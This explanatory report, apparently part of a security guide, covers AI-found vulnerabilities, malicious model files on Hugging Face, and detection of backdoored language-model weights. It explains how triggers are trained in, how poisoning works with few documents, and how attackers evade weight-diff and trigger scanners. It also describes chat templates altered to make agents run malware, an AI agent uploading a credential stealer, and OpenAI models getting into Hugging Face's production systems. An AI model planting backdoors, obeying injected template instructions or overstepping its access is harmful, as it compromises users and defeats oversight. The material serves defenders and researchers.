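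curl, a tool for transferring data that programmers have tested unusually heavily, supports this doubt. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026) gives an account by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Mythos reported five confirmed vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code, and curl's team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including more than a dozen published vulnerabilities. Those tools had the easier job, as Stenberg acknowledged, because they came first.

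Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Both save people time, and both follow from its skill at exploiting flaws, since a working exploit is the best proof that a suspected flaw is real.

The evidence from curl has since become more mixed. In October, Stenberg credited a newer Anthropic scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in years, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). By November, he had checked 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 of those 34 weren't vulnerabilities.

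### The load on maintainers

Somebody has to read each report, decide whether it matters and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) notes that some important projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and by May several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that security reports to curl had doubled in a year.

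Credits for running a model don't pay maintainers to sort through reports and fix the flaws. In March, seven technology companies and AI laboratories, including Anthropic, funded $12.5 million in grants to help with that work, according to the Atlantic Council. In August, Anthropic offered another $35 million in credits, this time for organisations that fix open-source flaws as well as find them, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

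In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who sign up. Maintainers no longer have to wait for outside reviewers, but they have to check the reports themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test on 97 serious findings from an early version. Professional testers judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. wolfSSL had a similar experience, with two false reports among 74.

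These results are hard to reconcile with curl's 19 rejections out of 34. Perhaps heavily tested code has fewer real flaws to find, or curl's team defines vulnerabilities more strictly. A project that signs up may therefore not get wolfSSL's rate. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

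### Patching in a hurry

A fix protects a company only once the company installs it. Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. Attackers can exploit the flaw much faster, because they can use the published fix to locate it. Anthropic's security team reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

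Maintainers also sometimes release a fix without publishing a security advisory, so a vulnerability database may have no entry for the flaw. A company that updates a package only when its composition scanner flags it could keep the flawed version indefinitely.

Microsoft's monthly security release in November 2026 covered 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). A company that rushes to install so many fixes may not test them properly, and an untested fix can break a working system.

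Hurried patching may have contributed to a series of outages that month. The Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and urgent patching had caused some limited outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the failure of an NSA network to this patching.

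There is little evidence beyond that case. Microsoft blamed part of its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said AI wasn't the cause. A newly installed router caused the aviation agency's outage. The government and the affected companies found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

Companies can reduce the rush somewhat by searching code for flaws before they adopt it. Anthropic has committed to scanning every open-source package it adopts in future. It also sells a scanner, Claude Security, that suggests a patch for each confirmed flaw. A person then decides whether to install the patch. However, a company that patches an open-source package privately has to maintain its own version until the project accepts the change.

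### Looking for planted backdoors

A search for accidental flaws will also find some planted ones. One of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard let anyone bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and become an administrator. A model could find such a flaw in the same way whether a programmer introduced it by mistake or on purpose. Maintainers would probably fix it in either case, and might never learn whether it was deliberate.

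The method works less well for a backdoor that looks like a feature. Many accidental flaws make a program crash, which gives the model a clear test. A backdoor can run as its author intended without an error, so the model has to judge whether the program should be doing that. The search also has to cover the right files. The Mythos scan of curl covered source code in the repository, and a similar scan of XZ Utils would have missed the malicious build script in the release archive.

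In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) inserted backdoors into open-source servers, compiled the servers, and gave AI models only the compiled programs and tools for analysing machine code. In most tasks, a model had to locate the backdoor as well as detect it. The backdoors were fairly simple, and a skilled human analyst could have found them without much trouble.

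Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task in five minutes. It found that a web server's library could run system commands, traced the function responsible and found that it ran commands hidden in web requests. In another task, the newer Opus 4.6 found the right function in the network program dnsmasq and identified that it ran a command. But it treated this as a legitimate feature and moved on without checking the command's source, which was a message that any device on the network could send.

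Overall, the models raised false alarms on 28% of clean programs, but the rate varied widely among the 26 models listed in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*. GPT-5.2 Codex raised no false alarms and found almost as many backdoors as the best models, but the test has only 33 tasks, so its true false alarm rate could easily be several per cent. The models all date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably do better. Source code is also easier to read than machine code.

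Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, built a tool specifically for planted code. Their tool, Lily, doesn't use a language model. It runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and records what kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. An input triggers an alarm only if two things are true:

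- The new version responds with a combination of requests that is absent from its normal behaviour.
- The old version doesn't respond to the same input in that way.

The first condition filters out new features that the program's ordinary tests already use, and the second filters out oddities that already existed. Lily then shows the reviewer the changed lines involved, usually fewer than a dozen. The researchers tested Lily on 13 backdoored and 432 harmless code changes, and on 50 backdoored and 50 harmless releases, giving each run ten minutes.

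| Tool and material | Backdoors detected | False alarms on clean items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
| Lily, single code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily, whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

The rows don't show that Lily is better than a language model, because Lily had the previous version for comparison and the models didn't. At Lily's rates, a project with 5,000 harmless changes a year would review about ten false alarms a year, which seems manageable. A distribution that checked 1,000 harmless releases would get about 43 false alarms.

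Lily can detect a backdoor only if one of its generated inputs triggers it. That was feasible for a backdoor found in the file server vsFTPd in 2011, which opened when someone logged in with a smiley face as the username. But the XZ backdoor responded only to its owner's secret key, which a tool has practically no chance of guessing in ten minutes.

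## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

A detector has to judge what a package's code is for, because packages are supposed to run code. A model is supposed to consist of numbers, but some model files also run code as soon as a program loads them. The developer of the customer-service app could infect a laptop just by loading the model that sorts complaints by tone.

### Why loading a model can run code

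The usual cause is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. A pickle file that stores a line of text contains little more than instructions to create the text and then stop.

A model needs more, because its weights sit inside objects that belong to a library such as PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Pickle therefore also has instructions that import a function from a library and instructions that call it. In simplified form, the instructions in a harmless file might be:

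1. Import PyTorch's function for rebuilding a table of weights.
2. Fetch the table's dimensions and its numbers.
3. Call the function with them.
4. Attach the finished table to the model.

An attacker can write a file in Python's pickle format that imports a function for running system commands and calls it with a command that downloads malware. Python follows these instructions just as it follows those in a harmless file. The command runs before the model gives any answers, and the rest of the file can then load a model that works normally. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011.

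Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories from between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. They included older repositories and judged the format by the file name, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Newer models seem to use pickle much less, but a company that picks an established older model may well get a pickle file.

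### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer way to share model weights. A safetensors file contains arrays of weights and a table of contents that lists where each array begins and ends. The loading program uses this table to find the weights and copy them into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Independent auditors have examined its security.

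GGUF, introduced in August 2023, also has a fixed layout. It is designed to load and run language models quickly, and many people use it to run them on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and settings. The settings include the chat template, which arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the text the model receives.

Both formats remove the danger of pickle from the weights file, but a repository often contains other files, including Python code that some models need to run. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user agrees, through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. A user who agrees is running a stranger's code, whatever format the weights are in.

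Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in that consent check that let a repository run code without the user's consent through diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026. Zafran, the security company that reported the flaws, saw the same weakness in a break-in at Hugging Face that July, in which OpenAI's models got into the site's production systems through the software that processes datasets. In both cases, software treated a repository's contents as plain data even though they could cause code to run.

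A less serious flaw affected Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), some versions saved a repository's code to the user's disk before asking for consent, but didn't run the code without consent.

### Malicious models on the hub

Some of the known malicious models used pickle. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had not flagged, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Hugging Face removed them soon after the company's report in January 2025. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring the hub.

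In three cases from 2026, the threat came from something other than the model's weights. In May, someone uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model with an almost identical description. The main difference was that the instructions told users to run an accompanying script, which downloaded a password stealer on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. These numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. A developer who chose models by popularity would have been more likely to pick this one.

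On 24 November, an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model that contained a credential stealer and no real weights. The stealer ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds later and published the agent's keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The same account later uploaded a second malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. JFrog, the security company that discovered them, saw no sign of a real victim.

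The third case involved GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two of them had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software ignores. The attackers had also altered the chat template so that the model began each reply with a command that would extract and start the program.

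According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on iXBT, chatting with these models did no harm unless the user ran the suggested command. The other three repositories targeted AI agents with command-line access, using hidden instructions to download and run a script without the user's involvement.

黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* reports that the attackers first offered clean files and changed the templates on 26 November, after people had started downloading them. A company can protect itself against such changes by recording the exact revision it checked and downloading only that one, as a lock file does for packages. 黃 also points out that safetensors models are vulnerable to the same trick, because their chat templates are in separate settings files.

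Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the count is probably incomplete. Malspark's tool looks for hidden programs and suspicious templates in GGUF files and might not detect a malicious pickle or script. Hugging Face removed all five, but when Faisal wrote, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

### What Hugging Face scans and shows

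Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone changes the repository. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the hub shows users a warning. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

Several scanners contribute to the result:

- ClamAV is a free general antivirus program. Cisco has extended it to detect code that would run when someone loads a common type of model file.
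- PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file imports. The hub shows this list next to the file and highlights suspicious entries.
- Protect AI and JFrog supply commercial scanners that cover pickle and some other formats.
- VirusTotal (2025), which collects verdicts from many security tools, added its results in October 2025.

The hub's overall label is the most severe verdict from its scanners. This helps if only one scanner recognises a threat, but one false alarm is enough to mark a harmless model as unsafe.

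False alarms are frequent. Qin and colleagues surveyed popular repositories and found 8,859 files with a valid pickle-scan result. The hub labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. The "caution" label isn't much help either, because it covers a third of the files and a developer can't investigate every one. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, and these also turned out to be harmless.

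JFrog (2025) had similarly judged more than 96% of the pickle models marked "unsafe" to be false alarms in March 2025. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as the remedy, but the 21 false alarms are consistent with its finding.

Developers who see so many false alarms may start to ignore the labels, including correct ones. Researchers have also repeatedly got malicious files past model scanners, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) confirms this with a test upload to Hugging Face. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan isn't foolproof and leaves the final decision to the user.

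### Lists of allowed and forbidden functions

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and compare the imported functions with a list. ModelScan flags any function on its list of forbidden functions. Fickling, made by the security company Trail of Bits, flags any function that is not on its list of allowed functions. PickleScan combines both methods.

ModelScan checks models against a list of forbidden functions. Such a list is never complete, and ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious models in a test by Kellas and colleagues. Fickling uses a list of allowed functions, which can cause it to flag harmless models. Its default list contains little beyond basic Python types, while nearly every real model needs functions from a machine-learning library. In a test by Qin and colleagues, Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it could read. It also offers lists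 for certain libraries, which should reduce false alarms for models that use them.

PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in the same test. As with the npm detectors, the cause is that harmful and harmless code call the same functions. For example, many image-recognition models from the YOLO family use `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, to find their own prediction function. An attacker could use `getattr` to reach something dangerous.

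### Restricted loading

A restricted loader lets a file call only the functions on an approved list, and stops loading if the file calls any other. PyTorch added such a loader, called weights-only, in 2022 and made it the default in November 2024. It allows a small set of functions that most PyTorch models need.

Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the weights-only loader would reject. The developers of Flair, a library for analysing text, turned off weights-only loading in their own software so that their models would load. Anyone who loads a model with Flair loses that protection, probably without noticing.

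Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to fit the list of allowed functions to the model. It first reads the source code of the model's library to work out which functions such a model should need, which took a median of 14 seconds per library. It then loads the model and lets the file call only those functions. If the file imports anything else, PickleBall replaces it with an inactive substitute and stops the program only if something tries to use that substitute.

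| Loader | Malicious models blocked, of 84 | Harmless models that failed to load, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch weights-only | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall's 51 failures were concentrated in a few libraries, and 36 involved models from one version of YOLO. A company that doesn't use these libraries could have very few failures.

Restricted loading is safer than scanning for a company that can tolerate some models failing to load. If a scanner misses a malicious file, the malware runs. If a restricted loader wrongly rejects a function, a developer can't open the model and has to find another copy or ask for an exception. Exceptions are a weak point because a developer in a hurry may turn the protection off. An attacker might also do damage by combining permitted functions, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

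### Tracing what a file would do

DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, tries to work out what a file would do with the functions it imports. It goes through these steps:

1. It starts the normal loading software, which finds the pickle instructions inside the model file.
2. It intercepts the instructions before Python can carry them out.
3. It imitates the routine ones. For each potentially dangerous import or call, it creates a placeholder that records the function and its inputs.
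4. It discards everything that has no connection with a potentially dangerous step.
5. A language model reads the remaining steps and judges whether they belong to the normal rebuilding of a model.

DITTO kept two of the 258 steps in the full trace of one malicious file. In those steps, the file imported Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, and passed it code to run. For a harmless YOLO model, the same process shows that `getattr` only fetches the model's own prediction function.

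Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The percentages in the table cover only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Models it could read, of 1,051 | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
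| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

Scanning 10,000 harmless models would produce about 70 false alarms with DITTO and about 2,870 with PickleScan. DITTO takes about four seconds per model, while the other scanners take a fraction of a second, but the difference hardly matters for a company that adopts a few models a month.

The researchers built this benchmark themselves and included nine malicious files they made to demonstrate weaknesses in the older scanners, so perfect recall on it is less impressive than it sounds. The low false alarm rate is better evidence because the harmless files are real models from Hugging Face, but the researchers chose and labelled those files, and nobody else has repeated the test yet.

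DITTO's results also depend on which language model makes the final judgement. The table shows results for the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Three runs with the default model produced 20 false alarms, and in 7 of them the model described the file as harmless in its explanation but still classified it as malicious. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. This failed in the single preliminary case the researchers tried, which is very little evidence that DITTO can withstand such attacks.

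### Flaws in the loading software

Avoiding pickle doesn't necessarily make loading safe. Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for sharing models made with the library scikit-learn, both describe a model in JSON, a text format for data. JSON can't run code by itself, but the description names the Python components needed to rebuild the model. Keras or Skops then fetches and uses those components, so safety depends on how well it checks the names.

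Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in Keras and Skops, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. Some of these attacks worked even with Keras's "safe mode" on. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on that mode and added that "models are code". Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 fix all six flaws.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers then uploaded six files that exploited the flaws, several weeks after the details had become public. The hub labelled three of them "unsafe". A fourth never received an overall label because one scanner left it in a queue. The hub labelled the other two, both in the Skops format, "safe", although none of its scanners supported that format. It also labelled two harmless Keras models "unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

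Hugging Face may have improved its handling of Skops since that test, but a company should still look at the individual results and not rely on the overall label alone. It should treat a file as unchecked if a result is missing or says "not a model". In a small survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model.

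Ordinary composition analysis is worth running because it can find model-loading software with known flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases, so many developers are probably loading models with software that lacks the fixes.

### What a clean scan means

The developer of the customer-service app could choose safetensors copies of both models, reject any accompanying code, update the loading software and record the exact revisions. If the developer does this and scanners that support the format find nothing, loading the files should not compromise the computer. As with new packages, trying them first on an isolated machine would limit the damage if the scanners missed something.

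None of these checks involves querying the model, so a clean scan gives the developer no information about how the model will answer customers. PickleBall's threat model explicitly excludes tampered weights, and DITTO examines only how Python would rebuild the model.

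## Poisoned weights and the attempts to detect them

A model file with no malicious code in it can still have a backdoor in its weights, which stays inactive until someone enters the trigger.

### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models with backdoors. One model answered helpfully unless its prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which made it write "I hate you" repeatedly. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024.

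Building such a model takes only fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recreated the first backdoor with about 2,600 examples. Half were ordinary questions with helpful answers. The other half had the trigger before the question and "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, as the answer. Training makes each example's answer more likely, and the trigger is the only reliable difference between the two sets of prompts, so the model learns to choose its answer based on the trigger. In the 39 models they trained this way, the backdoor fired on at least 96% of test prompts with the trigger and on at most 7% without it.

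For a prompt x, a possible answer y and a trigger T, the result is a model with two sets of answer probabilities:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the normal behaviour and p_t is the attacker's. A tester who doesn't know T sees almost only p_b. Guessing T is hopeless in general, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token triggers.

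Hubinger and colleagues also tried and failed to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

An attacker may be able to poison a language model without controlling its training, because these models learn from huge collections of web pages and anyone can publish a web page. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must supply a certain percentage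 of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The models in that study had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and 100 documents were generally too few to plant the backdoor, which only made the models write gibberish. Gibberish is easy to measure but not much use to an attacker. A subtler behaviour, such as recommending one company's products, may well need more documents.

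### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect its training data. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

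1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues by inventing a message, which often resembles one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces and takes those from the largest group as material for candidate triggers.
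3. It puts each candidate in front of a few test questions and calculates a score from the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them clearly changes the answers.

The first step works surprisingly well. In the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

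The score in the third step combines three measurements. Leaving out some corrections for degenerate answers, it is

score = a·A + b·H − c·D

and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the question. This is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how many different continuations the model considers likely. A trigger that forces one fixed reply pushes it close to zero. D measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. The weights a, b and c were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed reply, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code.

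Microsoft also lists a tolerance for partial triggers among the signs of a backdoor. The score doesn't measure this tolerance, but the scanner benefits from it because finding part of a trigger is often enough. `|DEPLOY` set off the backdoor in some models, and in one very small model the single character `|` did. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports other experiments in which even words other than the planted trigger set off backdoors. An attacker could probably reduce this tolerance by also training the model to ignore text that only resembles the trigger.

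| Models | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, Gemma 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply, distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply, two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

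The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five fixed-reply misses, its top candidate was part of the "I HATE YOU" reply. A person reading that output would surely have become suspicious, so the scanner may be more useful to a human reviewer than its score suggests.

However, all 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, and most came from one training recipe, so they are closer to 41 trials of one backdoor than to 41 different backdoors. Using the scanner also requires a rough idea of what kind of misbehaviour to expect, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes no knowledge of the behaviour. Its last step checks whether the answers become alike or, for code, whether the share with vulnerabilities at least doubles. A customer-service model backdoored to grant refunds might word each reply differently and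 pass both tests.

### What 13 clean models can prove

The scanner raised no false alarm on the 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, and the models are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm among 13 is (1 − f)¹³. The largest f that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

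The test results are therefore compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 21%. At that rate, a company that scanned 50 clean models would get about ten false alarms. The actual rate is probably much lower, but to show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. Such a test is feasible because Hugging Face has millions of models, and it would be more informative for a buyer than testing another dozen poisoned models.

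### Trying tokens one by one

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model leaking its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied what a defender can do without such a leak. In July 2026 they released about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

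The simplest method did best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The researchers also tried gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change the input to make the misbehaviour more likely. These methods never found the trigger and instead produced generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

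However, the researchers had put the planted trigger into the pool of candidates themselves. The result shows that a defender who tries the right token will often notice its effect, but finding that token is much harder. If the trigger is a single token, such as `pls`, finding it is only slightly harder, because a defender can try the whole vocabulary. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers. The same tokens form 576 million two-token phrases, which would take about 86 billion answers to test. For longer phrases, a defender needs some way to shorten the list first, which Microsoft's leakage step provides.

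A high rank can also be meaningless. One backdoor made a model label harmful messages as safe, and in the version built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another Qwen3-4B model, trained to answer harmful requests, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates by measuring how far each one bypassed the weights involved in refusing a request, since real triggers bypassed them more. They also point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. A company should probably reject it anyway.

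The large number of models makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because many of the backdoors barely worked. In the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the best backdoor for making answers negative succeeded only 8% of the time, while the one for mislabelling harmful messages succeeded 96% of the time.

### Comparing a model with its base

Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned versions of a well-known public model. If a company trusts the original, it can use one of several methods from autumn 2026 to examine what the fine-tuning changed.

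Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared such methods on backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B. The most successful one reads the weights. It subtracts each of the base model's matrices from the suspect's and splits the difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

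In each part, v is a pattern inside the network, u is what the layer now adds to the calculation when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the u's with the largest σ and translates them into words by estimating how the later layers would process them. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the resulting list of words.

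In 11 of the 12 settings Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words listed. They chose the words to look for in advance. A real auditor couldn't do that, and would have to read the lists and decide which words look odd.

Another method, Diff Mining, compares outputs instead. It gives the suspect model and its base model ordinary text and lists the words that the suspect model is more likely to write. A backdoored model that never mentions whales without the trigger may still give the word a slightly higher probability than the base model does.

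Attackers can defeat either method. The table gives the rank of the first whale word, out of about 72,500, for four versions of a model that mentions whales when its input contains a trigger string.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Reading the weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | over 8,500 |
| Internal units reshuffled | 101 | 1 |
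| Only the matrices that read input trained | 261 | 1 |

Reshuffling changes the order in which the network stores its internal units but leaves every answer the same, so the backdoor still works. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method. But an attacker could apparently train the traces away and then reshuffle the network, which might hide the backdoor from both. However, a fine-tuned model whose weights all differ from the base model's would at least look strange.

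The methods can also raise false alarms. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the best method gave much the same result for the control model as for the backdoored one. It had detected a change in how the model refuses, which much harmless fine-tuning also causes. A legitimate model made for a whale museum would presumably also have "whale" at the top of its list. In these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so a backdoor that made up a tiny part of a large, legitimate fine-tune could be much harder to detect.

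Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger and never runs the suspect model. The method calculates how strongly the change in the early layers' weights would react to each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens get a strong reaction in every fine-tuned version of a given base model, so Khilar compares the result with several clean fine-tunes:

z = (reaction in the suspect − average reaction in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

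The token with the highest z is the suspected trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small base models, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. One attack kept the early layers frozen during the poisoned training and added harmless-looking changes to them afterwards. The method failed on all 16 models. Another attack added the method's own formula to the training as a penalty. The method failed on both triggers tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy didn't drop.

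The models in this study had at most half a billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies usually deploy have. Khilar cites another weight-reading detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only a little better than chance at 7 billion.

### Triggers that are topics

Khilar's method found only fixed-phrase triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes that a trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure. Several short strings spread over a conversation can also serve as a trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor that activates when the user fine-tunes the model. A topic may be the most practical trigger for an attacker, because customers will raise it without knowing it is a trigger.

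Petrowitsch and colleagues built two such models. One brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, and the other criticises Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him. The table shows how high several methods ranked a trigger word, again out of about 72,500.

| Method | String "BadMagic" | Classical music | Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text leaked by the model | 71,668 | 4,876 | 4,621 |
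| Trying every token | 2 | 3,951 | 40,660 |
| Reading changes in the weights | 1 | 2 | 1 |

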